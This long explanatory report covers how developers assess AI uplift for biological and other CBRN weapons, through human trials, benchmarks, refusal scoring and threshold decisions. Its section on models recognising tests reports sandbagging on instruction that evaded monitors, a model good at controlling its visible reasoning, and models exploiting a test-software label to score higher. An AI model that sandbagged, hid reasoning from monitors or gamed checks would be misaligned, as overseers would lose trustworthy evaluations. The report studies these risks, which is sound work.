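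They added this last condition because models already do so well on planning tests that further gains would change little. That makes sense when comparing a new model with the previous one. But OpenAI's and Google's baselines exclude today's chatbots, so the condition would leave out some of the harm their thresholds are meant to count.

### Whether rough numbers mislead

A figure as precise as $67.9 billion looks like a measurement, and people may repeat it without its assumptions. The precision can also give what Koessler and colleagues call "an added veneer of plausibility" to an estimate that a company has deliberately kept low.

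But a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down. Numbers also reveal disagreements that words such as "significant" hide. Murray and colleagues point out that events can show a number to be wrong. If analysts predict that AI will increase cyber damage tenfold and the damage hardly changes, they know they were wrong.

We can rarely correct estimates of biological weapons risk by observing how many attacks succeed. In a hypothetical example, ten groups a year each attempt an attack with a 0.04 percent chance of success, so the chance of a decade without a successful attack is 96 percent. If a model makes each attempt four times as likely to succeed, that chance is still 85 percent. Ten years without a successful attack would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate was right. The historical record can still rule out extreme estimates,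 such as one that implied several successful attacks every year.

Even so, unstated assumptions are worse, because nobody can challenge them. Readers can question the 60 percent success rate in the cyber estimate only because Anterola and colleagues published it alongside the 8.4 percent. Koessler and colleagues also suggest involving outside assessors and having different people estimate different stages, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the total towards the answer they wanted.

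## Experiments that compare people with and without AI

Uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with people who do not, can replace some of these guesses with measurements. Participants write plans, answer difficult questions or do harmless laboratory work as a substitute for making a weapon. The results depend heavily on which substitute is used. In two trials with models from mid-2025, AI roughly tripled novices' accuracy on biology questions but made no significant difference to whether they could finish a sequence of laboratory tasks.

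### How an uplift trial works

Suppose the 200 beginners who tried to make croissants had chosen their own groups. The most determined might have picked the AI model, and they would then have succeeded partly because of their determination. Random assignment addresses this problem by using chance to spread determination, talent and kitchen experience across both groups.

Organisers also have to decide what the comparison group may use. Almost any model would look valuable next to a group without the internet, so most trials allow ordinary web searches and block AI. This setup roughly matches OpenAI's and Google's baselines, but not Anthropic's baseline for CB-2, which includes the AI models of 2023.

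Judges should score the work blind, without knowing who used the model, because a judge who expects AI to help may mark its users' work more generously. The organisers should also write down in advance which outcome they will use to judge whether the model helped. If they measured ten unrelated outcomes and accepted a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, they would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

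Even a well-run trial can miss a real effect. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size, and it depends heavily on the success rate. If a model raised the success rate from 40% to 70%, a trial with 100 people in each group would almost certainly detect the effect. If the model raised it from 2% to 4%, the same trial would usually miss the effect, even though the success rate had doubled.

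### The early planning studies

In the first trials, participants wrote plans for an attack. In a 2024 RAND study, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks, either with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues, who review the earlier trials, report that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). This p-value means that if the model had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64 percent of the time.

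This result is only weak evidence against uplift, because a study of fifteen teams could have detected only a very large effect and the models dated from the summer of 2023. The teams also used public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the result reflects both what the models could do and how well their safeguards worked.

OpenAI's 2024 study was larger, with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and gave the experts a version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons it made. An Anthropic trial with 30 experts and Claude 3 found no significant uplift either.

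### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A person may write a plan that looks good but be unable to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested novices on hands-on work. This is the trial with 153 novices that Transformer described. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

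Most of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three tasks made up the core sequence, which resembles making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out which items they needed from the laboratory's stock.

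All participants received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use both AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block some biological requests. The internet group could read online forums but not post on them, because an expert might have helped them.

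Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled the two groups' samples together, so the testers did not know who had used AI. The participants did know, which is unavoidable in this kind of trial. Before the trial began, the organisers registered its main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. After it ended, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success because the materials they had supplied made the original target too hard. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new target to favour either one.

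The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group to which all three model developers belong, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design, and the blind scoring made it hard for anyone to influence the result.

### What nine successes can reveal

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The table shows the number who succeeded at each task, calculated from the published rates.

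| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Success rate with AI divided by rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 | 63 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 |

The ratio for the core sequence is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead.

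The organisers had expected far more people to succeed, and planned for rates of 18.8 percent without AI (about 14 people) and 40.4 percent with it (about 31). Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would have meant nine or ten successes in the AI group instead of about five.

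In percentage points, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, so the increase of more than 20 points that the organisers had planned for is very unlikely. However, AI may still have doubled a small chance of success. For a rare, catastrophic attack, that would double the expected harm.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 percent. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but they had not planned this analysis in advance.

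The figure of 1.42 is a prediction for a new task similar to those in the trial. For the core sequence, the same model gave an estimate of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. It would therefore be wrong to cube 1.42 and conclude that AI nearly triples success across the core sequence.

### Where AI helped in the laboratory

The clearest benefit was in growing cells. The AI group did this about six days sooner on average, and 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80 percent and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). But the organisers did not adjust for testing several tasks, and people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a purely random group.

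People with AI also tended to get further into each task, even when they did not finish. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who gives up early is missing from every later step, but it does suggest that AI helped people get started. A novice who is further along after eight weeks might succeed given six months, but the trial could not test that.

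The chat records show why assembling DNA went worse. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA the models often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group made its first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no better at requesting the right ones.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle a dish of cells may teach more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

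The participants may have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the work includes judging by eye whether cells are healthy. However, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, though that comparison was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. Hong and colleagues think that written tests may exaggerate how useful models are to untrained people and that their own trial may understate what better-trained novices could do.

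*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). Respondents expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much the models would help them.

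### The same generation of models on written questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in the same month as Hong and colleagues' study. The researchers, mainly from Scale AI, an AI company, and SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. Some were multiple-choice questions and others involved programming. The novices had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems.

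Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to more than 17 percent with it. On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The study is less rigorous than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it, so the results on those questions depend on a very small group. Only the 47 people who did the programming and longer problems worked either with AI or without it throughout. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which would have helped them use the AI more effectively.

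Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and they conclude that the safeguards hardly limited misuse. This is weak evidence, because a participant who doesn't mention a refusal may never have asked for anything that a safeguard should block.

### Why the two results differ

Part of the difference comes from how the two teams express their results. Zhang and colleagues headline a figure of 4.16, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and describe it as how many times more accurate people were with AI. The figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer with and without AI. The corresponding ratio of success rates is about 3.5. Newer models can't explain the difference, because both studies used the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini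 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The two measures can differ considerably. In the laboratory trial, the result for growing cells is 1.25 as a ratio of success rates but about 1.8 as a ratio of odds. The 4.16 figure and the laboratory estimate of 1.42 are different quantities, so they are not directly comparable. The gap between 3.5 and 1.42 is still large.

The written questions also left more room for improvement. Novices who had only the internet answered about one in 20 correctly. In the laboratory, 55 percent of the internet group managed to grow cells, so even a perfect assistant could have multiplied that rate by no more than 1.8. Limited room for improvement does not explain the result for the core sequence, where only 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded. The difficulty there seems to have been assembling DNA, which was hard for everyone and was also where the models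 gave wrong answers.

A more basic difference is that a novice can copy the model's answer on a written test but has to act on it in a laboratory. Many test participants copied the models' answers, and on several sets of questions the models scored higher alone than with a novice involved. On one set in molecular biology, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices with AI scored 25 percent. A novice in a laboratory also has to describe whatever goes wrong, whereas on a written test an expert has already put the problem into precise technical words.

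Novices did no better with AI on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem, scoring 58 percent without it and 53 percent with it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper on which the problem was based. They suspect that this left the model with less to add, since AI is good at finding the right source. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks came from better searching, and people who already had good documents would gain less. But the organisers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is weak evidence.

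### Amazon's trial of 527 planners

Gupta and colleagues also studied planning, in a much larger trial that covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. The 527 participants were non-specialists with a little relevant education, except in the nuclear part, which required no background. One group wrote a plan using ordinary internet search, then revised it on a second day with an unreleased AI model. A second group wrote a plan without the model and did not revise it, and a third used the model from the start.

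This design tests whether AI helps someone create a plan, by comparing people who started with the model and people who never had it, and whether AI improves an existing plan, by comparing the first group's two versions. But a second version might be better anyway because the writer has had more time to think, and the trial had no group that revised its plans without AI.

The researchers decided in advance what would count as material uplift. The gain on at least one score had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it had to equal at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear in both new and revised plans. Specialists scored the plans blind.

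Only the radiological plans met this standard. Among these, the clearest gains were in the technical quality of plans that people had written with the model from the start. Biological plans were the least concerning. Amazon then added training and content filters to address the problem, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model fell below the threshold when they retested it.

The specialists also judged whether the model taught as well as an experienced teacher with a doctorate. It reached that level for 19 percent of the biological plans and 69 percent of the chemical ones, yet neither kind of plan showed material uplift. Ordinary internet search may have helped nearly as much as the model.

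The rule can miss an increase in risk when success is unlikely. Technical specialists gave biological plans written with the model an average 7 percent chance of delivering the weapon and a 2.6 percent chance of causing the intended casualties. Neither score could have risen by the required ten points, even if the chance without the model had been zero. A model could therefore triple a very small chance of mass casualties without meeting the rule on the casualty score, which measures the harm most directly. Other scores, such as technical accuracy, could still have met the rule.

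### Anthropic's twofold signal

Anthropic runs smaller trials to help assess its own models. In one, reported in 2025, participants worked on plans for acquiring biological weapons. Each group had eight to ten people. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, according to Gupta and colleagues. For Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, the ratio was 1.70. Zhang and colleagues note that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

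Another trial tested biologists with doctorates on a difficult virology task. Anthropic treated a ratio of 2 as a signal of possible concern. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. The figure of 2.53 came from a trial with different people and tasks, so the results do not conflict.

A ratio of 1.97 is below the signal, but trials of this size are too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Suppose each group had ten people and the average score without AI was 0.30. If one person in the AI group scored 0.2 higher, the group's average would rise by 0.02 and the ratio would rise by about 0.07, to 2.04.

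The signal also becomes harder to reach as the comparison group improves. If people with only the internet scored 0.20, people with AI would have to score 0.40. If the internet-only group scored 0.55, even perfect answers from everyone with AI would give a ratio of only 1.82. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026 alongside Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. That is lower than the ratio for Opus 4.5, but we can't use the comparison to judge whether the newer model was less dangerous unless the tasks and the scoring were the same.

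For catastrophic misuse, whether any plan would work matters more than how much the model raises the average score. In the 2026 trial, even the best plans were not fully viable. A model could double the average score even though every plan would still fail, or raise it by only 20 percent but make a few plans viable. The ratio of average scores doesn't show whether any plan would work, so Anthropic also has to look at the errors that remain.

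### Trials and real attackers

Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier RAND paper that lists recruitment, realism and statistical power among the main difficulties of such trials. An unrealistic trial can make success easier or harder than it would be for an attacker. The laboratory trial made it easier by supplying the building, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and by letting participants do the tasks separately without joining them into one process. But the trial also stopped after eight weeks, while someone determined to build a weapon could spend years on it, and its participants were paid students who were not allowed to study at home.

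These trials also provide more evidence about novices than about skilled people in a laboratory. OpenAI's and Anthropic's experts wrote answers and plans, and Hong and colleagues tested people with almost no training. The novice results don't show whether AI would help a virologist more or less than it helps a novice. It might help more, because a virologist would be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful questions, or less, because a virologist already knows most of what the model would say.

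Trials also take longer than models stay current. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Participants got GPT-5 only in the trial's last weeks, so they did most of their work with older models. The trial took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026). In the same piece, a co-organiser writes that the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of people who can manage them, more than a lack of money. The co-organiser expects later trials to go faster.

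The delay matters especially for AI agents. Participants in the laboratory trial mostly asked a chatbot questions and carried out its instructions themselves. Hong and colleagues point out that newer AI systems built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, the kind of work in which the models' errors hindered participants. An agent that could check its own sequences might remove that obstacle, but the novice might still be unable to keep cells alive. Hong and colleagues therefore advise against using their result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could do, particularly once someone connects models to tools that automate laboratory work.

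Realism is less of a problem in cyber security. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cyber security challenges so that researchers could measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers.

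## Tests of what the model or agent can do by itself

Trials with people take months, so developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a model attempts alone. Evaluators compare its score with the scores of human experts or with a threshold they chose. The simplest benchmarks consist of factual questions. Lee and colleagues consider these poor guides to risk in general, because they test what a model knows and not how well it can apply that knowledge.

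### Questions about laboratory work

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to practical laboratory work. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The questions cover methods with both legitimate and harmful uses, but leave out openly hazardous material.

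A group of 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on the test. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 percent and beat every expert who had taken the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a score of 55.8 percent for Astra. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 48 percent, according to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*.

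The all-or-nothing scoring makes the gap between models and experts look larger. If a question has six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 78 percent of the time will get the whole question right about 22 percent of the time, the experts' average. Someone who is right about each statement 91 percent of the time will score about 57 percent, close to Astra's result. Still, strict scoring is reasonable for laboratory work, where one wrong step can ruin an experiment.

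OpenAI uses this test and three others to judge whether a model has reached its High threshold. All four concern troubleshooting, because OpenAI thinks a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice.

| Test | Content | Human reference score | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions on virology experiments | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
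| ProtocolQA | 108 questions on errors in common published procedures | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge test | 60 questions on things people usually learn from colleagues or by doing the work | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 scientists) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

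Oddly, Astra fell short of the experts on well-known procedures but beat them on unpublished ones. This may be partly because the two tests used different small groups of experts. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so one or two unusually good or careless participants could move the threshold by several points.

Like the written questions in the trials with novices, all four tests leave out noticing the problem and carrying out the advice.

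### Designing something new

Tests for OpenAI's Critical threshold deal with biological design, where there may be no known answer to recall. In four current tests, a model must predict the results of real experiments, such as how changes to a human protein affect its function. Three of the four are new and use unpublished data, so the model can't have seen the answers in training.

Astra stayed below OpenAI's threshold on all four tests. On the protein test it scored 0.40, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and a threshold of 0.60. On a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell assemble, it scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as Sol and below the threshold of 0.600. If the thresholds are in the right place, these tests can therefore still distinguish models that would cause concern from those that would not.

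OpenAI set the thresholds on the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. The thresholds reflect opinions about how good a model's predictions would have to be to cause concern, not scores that human experts achieved. OpenAI also chose harmless proteins and viruses that can't spread between people for the tasks. This makes the tests safer to run, but it is unclear how well the results carry over to a dangerous design problem.

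Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had experts take the same tests as the AI in *ABC-Bench*. Biologists with doctorates or similar experience spent 175 hours on three tasks that combine biology and programming. One task was to design DNA fragments that would join into a longer sequence, another was to write a program for a laboratory robot, and the third concerned the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The experts' average scores were between 20 and 33 percent.

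All eight AI agents beat the median expert on every task where they had a usable score, and some got perfect scores on the first two tasks. They scored lower on the third, which has no published procedure. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are good at applying established methods but weaker at solving new problems.

The comparison is probably unfair to the experts. A biologist would normally design DNA fragments with dedicated software or by hand, but in this study they had to write code, and some of their errors were programming errors. Agents may therefore have beaten biologists at programming more than at biology, although their programming ability would still help a user who can't program. The experts were also paid a fixed amount for each task if they made a reasonable effort, and Liu and colleagues think feedback after the first task would have raised the experts' later scores.

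### Choosing and running scientific software

The RAND study by Lee and colleagues tested agents built on seven leading models. In the first part, the agents had to identify which biological tool suited a given purpose, and they could search the web. Many scored around 80 percent when the question described what the tool should do, but all did worse when they had to work this out from a realistic design problem. In the second part, the agents had to operate two tools. Most could do so at least some of the time, but few did so consistently.

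The failures in the second part often came from mishandled data or difficulty working unaided. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user might struggle to predict what an agent needs to be told. RAND scored whether the agents followed a sensible process, but it ran no laboratory experiments and did not check whether their designs would work.

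These results are still a large advance on the first tests of this kind. Lee and colleagues note that when OpenAI tested models on a task with AlphaFold, its 2024 model o1 scored zero and a specially trained version of GPT-4o succeeded 10 percent of the time.

A real project would require many such steps in a row. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) divides a protein design project into tasks (nine in the version SecureBio used) and scores each one separately, which shows where an agent gets stuck. But an agent that completes each of nine tasks 90 percent of the time would complete the whole series only about 39 percent of the time if it could not correct its mistakes.

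*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) argues more broadly that earlier tests either measure only whether a model has dangerous knowledge or limit its tools to side tasks, so they don't measure whether an agent can improve a design over repeated attempts. This gap matters because an agent differs most from a chatbot in its ability to make repeated attempts. A test that filled the gap would be closer to the harmful work itself, so evaluators would have to consider whether it was safe to run or publish.

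### When models pass the tests

A swimming teacher might keep children out of the deep end until they can swim one length. A child who can't is clearly not ready. But once every child in the class can, the test no longer helps the teacher decide who would be safe in the sea.

Dangerous-capability tests are easier than making a weapon, so a low score is evidence that a model can't make one. Once models pass a test, evaluators call it saturated and can no longer use it to rule out that ability.

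A test can stop being useful for ruling out expert knowledge even when a model scores well below 100 percent. Astra got more than four in ten questions wrong on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the test can still show whether the next model is better. But Astra already outscores nearly all the experts, so the test can't show that Astra lacks an expert's knowledge. Of OpenAI's four troubleshooting tests, only ProtocolQA could still support a rule-out. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench.

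Evaluators can replace a saturated test with a harder one. SecureBio's World Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 percent, above every expert except one who had answered only two questions. Tests of written knowledge may therefore saturate quickly, however obscure the knowledge. Tests of predicting unpublished experimental results should stay useful longer because the answers aren't in any text, which may be why developers now rely on such tests for their upper thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also lists the virus shell test under its evaluations for CB-2.

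### Weak elicitation

A low score is reassuring only if evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability, a process they call elicitation. OpenAI tried several methods on Astra but still describes Astra's scores as a lower bound on what the model could do.

The robot task shows that a little help can make a large difference. When Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini in simulation, it often failed to check its own programs, even though it had software for doing so. They then had it run a real robot on a harmless DNA task, with a person passing on any error messages. The model usually fixed each error at once and the experiment worked all three times, so an evaluator who had seen only the simulation would have underestimated the model.

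The way a test is set up can sometimes obscure what a model knows. In one design test that OpenAI has since retired, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Only one was correct each time, but the model was not told this. Astra scored zero. Someone who knew there was one right answer could have scored about 20 percent by guessing, so Astra's result probably reflects how it interpreted the task more than its knowledge of proteins.

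### Refusals that hide ability

When safety training makes a model refuse a test question, evaluators have to decide how to score the refusal, and their choice can determine whether the model passes.

Astra's score of 63.3 percent on the 60-question tacit knowledge test is equivalent to 38 correct answers. Counting its 16 refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct would raise the total to 54, or 90 percent. Leaving those 16 questions out would make the score 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. The threshold is 80 percent, so Astra is below it under the first method and above it under the other two.

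OpenAI uses the highest figure because it wants a cautious upper limit. Liu and colleagues leave refusals out, which can mislead if a model refuses the hardest questions, especially when refusals are common. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions in a test about dangerous human pathogens, but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered.

SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task but then supplied part of the solution. Scoring every refusal as zero would miss this partial help.

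Developers can avoid much of the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for its tests of the Critical threshold. The helpful-only version of Astra scored slightly higher than the ordinary one on some design tests and slightly lower on the protein test, so refusals probably don't explain why Astra stayed below those thresholds. Outside evaluators can run such tests only if the developer gives them access to a helpful-only version.

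### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. The model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic thought this might mean that its tests underestimate misuse in ordinary settings. Alternatively, it suggested, the model may spot malicious requests partly by considering whether they are tests.

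That experiment concerned what the model was willing to do. In tests of ability, the greater worry is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Developers look for it partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without getting caught, OpenAI's monitors failed to detect the sandbagging. The results show no sign that Astra sandbagged without being told to, but they make it less reassuring when monitors find nothing.

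Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. However, the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

A model can also score higher by recognising features of a test. In OpenAI's retired protein test, some unfinished versions of the model worked out from a label in the test's software that there was only one right answer. OpenAI discovered this by reading records of what the models had done, because the final score would not have shown it.

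### What outsiders can check

To judge a score, a reader needs to know how hard the test was, who the human experts were, which version of the model evaluators tested, and how they handled refusals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting such details for chemical and biological benchmarks, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to assess what developers publish.

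*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025, which were written before the standard existed. Gupta and colleagues cite the STREAM work as finding that no model report fully met the criteria. This is unsurprising for reports that predate the criteria, and it is weak evidence about more recent ones. OpenAI's report on Astra, for example, gives the number of questions, the size of most expert groups, the thresholds, and scores with and without refusals.

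Two results reported under the same test name may come from different sets of questions, so comparing them can be misleading. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its virology score covers only questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1 percent, and warns against treating that score as a result for the full test. It also says the full test has 279 questions, while OpenAI and SecureBio give 322.

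Outsiders can't repeat a test if its questions are secret, even when the report is complete. There are good reasons to keep them secret, since a published question may end up in a model's training data and some questions could help an attacker. Independent testing partly solves this problem because readers don't have to rely only on a company's account of its own product. SecureBio runs its own tests on models from several developers, but it had access to the pre-release GPT-5.5 for just over a week, and OpenAI decided which versions it could test.

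### From a high score to real uplift

The best argument for using scores as early warnings is that evaluators can test every new model before release, while results from trials with people come later. Safeguards also take time to build, and a developer that waited for proof of uplift might get it only after people had been using the model for months.

High scores have so far been a poor guide to what novices achieve with a model's help. Models with expert-level scores or ratings gave novices no confirmed uplift in the laboratory trial or in most of Amazon's planning trial. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend treating such ratings as a preliminary signal rather than a finding of risk. False alarms can also do harm, because the stricter safeguards they prompt can block legitimate biologists.

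The two positions are compatible if developers treat a score as a reason to investigate. The first time a model outscores experts, a developer has good grounds to add temporary safeguards and start a trial with people. When the next model scores a few points higher on the same test, the developer learns much less, because the earlier score was already a reason to investigate.

An agent can do computer work without the user's help, so its own score on that work may be close to what a novice could achieve with it. Evaluators still need to test people to measure uplift in laboratory work.

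## How developers decided whether a model had crossed a threshold

Before releasing a model, the company that built it has to decide how to treat it, usually based on test scores that are hard to interpret and only a few small trials with people.

### Who gathers the evidence and who decides

The system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes Anthropic's procedure. Specialists test several versions of a model during training, using automated tests, uplift trials, assessments by outside organisations, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

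A system card covers one new model. Anthropic also plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its models and their safeguards. The first was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. If a new model is significantly more capable than any model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company must explain how the new model changes that analysis.

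OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, recommends removing that power. The index also says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of senior executives. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade any company received.

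### Ruling out a crossing

When developers can't rule out that a model has crossed one of the lower thresholds, they treat it as though it has, as a precaution. This blocks some legitimate biologists if the model is safe, but treating a dangerous model as safe could contribute to mass deaths.

Once a developer has failed to rule out a threshold for one model, it is unlikely to rule it out for a stronger one. Anthropic wrote that it would treat Mythos 5 as over the CB-1 threshold unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The automated tests for CB-1 gave mixed results. The model scored 0.91 on one long virology task and 0.77 on another, where Anthropic considered scores above 0.80 notable. It far outscored the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test, but did not reach the first level of concern on a test about how DNA suppliers screen orders. Anthropic attributed the 0.77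 to shorter answers that skipped steps the scoring rewarded, and still treated the model as CB-1.

*Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Mythos Preview, notes that the company's 2026 policy puts less weight on yes-or-no verdicts and more on overall risk. Anthropic's practical reason is that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less if it already has the safeguards the threshold calls for. This reasoning is sensible for CB-1, whose safeguards have existed since 2025, but less helpful for a threshold whose safeguards a developer is still building.

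### The first precautionary determinations

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out the lower threshold, then called CBRN-3. The company had tested it with uplift trials, expert red-teaming and several sets of virology tasks. Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it released Opus 4 with them in place. These safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous biological requests.

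Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time but kept it under its ordinary safeguards. Sonnet 4 had improved people's plans less in the acquisition trial. In February 2026, Anthropic still described it as noticeably weaker than its leading model in biology and chemistry.

Anthropic then focused on ruling out that its models had crossed the next threshold. In the system card for Opus 4.1, a modest update to Opus 4, it listed its main biological tests under the heading "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations" and now called the tests for the lower threshold "additional".

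OpenAI's High threshold in biology describes a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025, OpenAI treated a system as High in biology as a precaution for the first time. The system was ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 the following month. In both cases, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

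In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached CBRN uplift level 1. The company's reason was that the model's answers were accurate and sometimes usable, but generally not complete or detailed enough to make a significant difference to people with low or medium resources.

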